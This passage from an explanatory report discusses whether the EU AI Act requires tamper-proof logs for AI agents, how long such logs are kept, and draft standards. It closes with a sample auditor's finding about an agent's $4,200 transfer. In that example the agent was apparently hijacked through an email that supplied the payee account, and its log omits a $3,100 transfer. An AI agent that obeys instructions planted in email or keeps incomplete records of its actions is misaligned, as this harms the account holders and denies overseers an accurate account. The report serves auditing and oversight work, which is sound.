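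None of the three articles requires tamper evidence or attestation. Emirdag summarizes Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging", which goes further than the article's text. Birkholz and colleagues write that all the frameworks they compared require some protection against unauthorized changes to logs. Their list of explicit requirements cites payment-card rules, US federal cloud rules, an audit standard for service companies and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but no provision of the AI Act. A provider might therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log that an administrator could edit, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may call for some protection.

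Technical standards could raise that minimum. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a European standard on logging, has a clause on log protection. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, describes a related international draft that calls for secure storage, backups and control over who can read, write or delete logs. It doesn't mention attestation among the draft's requirements. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the European standard is meant to create a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider who follows it is assumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

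Six months may also be too short for a dispute. Payment-card rules require 12 months of logs, with three months immediately available, and Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months for agent records. The AI Act's retention duties cover the logs that the system generates automatically, but not expressly the quotes, certificates and outside roots that an auditor needs to verify those logs. A customer who wants these preserved should include that requirement in the contract.

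### A model finding

Suppose the log's binding and the witness's roots pass their checks, the account isn't on the supplier list, and the agent's saved context shows that the account number came from an email. The auditor could then write:

> The bank's records confirm the $4,200 transfer in entry 731. Approved software held the signing key at the noon and midnight checks, and an independent witness's records rule out changes after 18:00. Forgery is very unlikely, assuming nobody had extracted the machine's keys. The money went to an account outside the supplier list, and the agent took the account number from an email. Hijacking through that email is the most likely explanation, but tampering in memory between the checks remains possible. The log omits a $3,100 transfer from the company's account at 20:12, so it does not list every payment.
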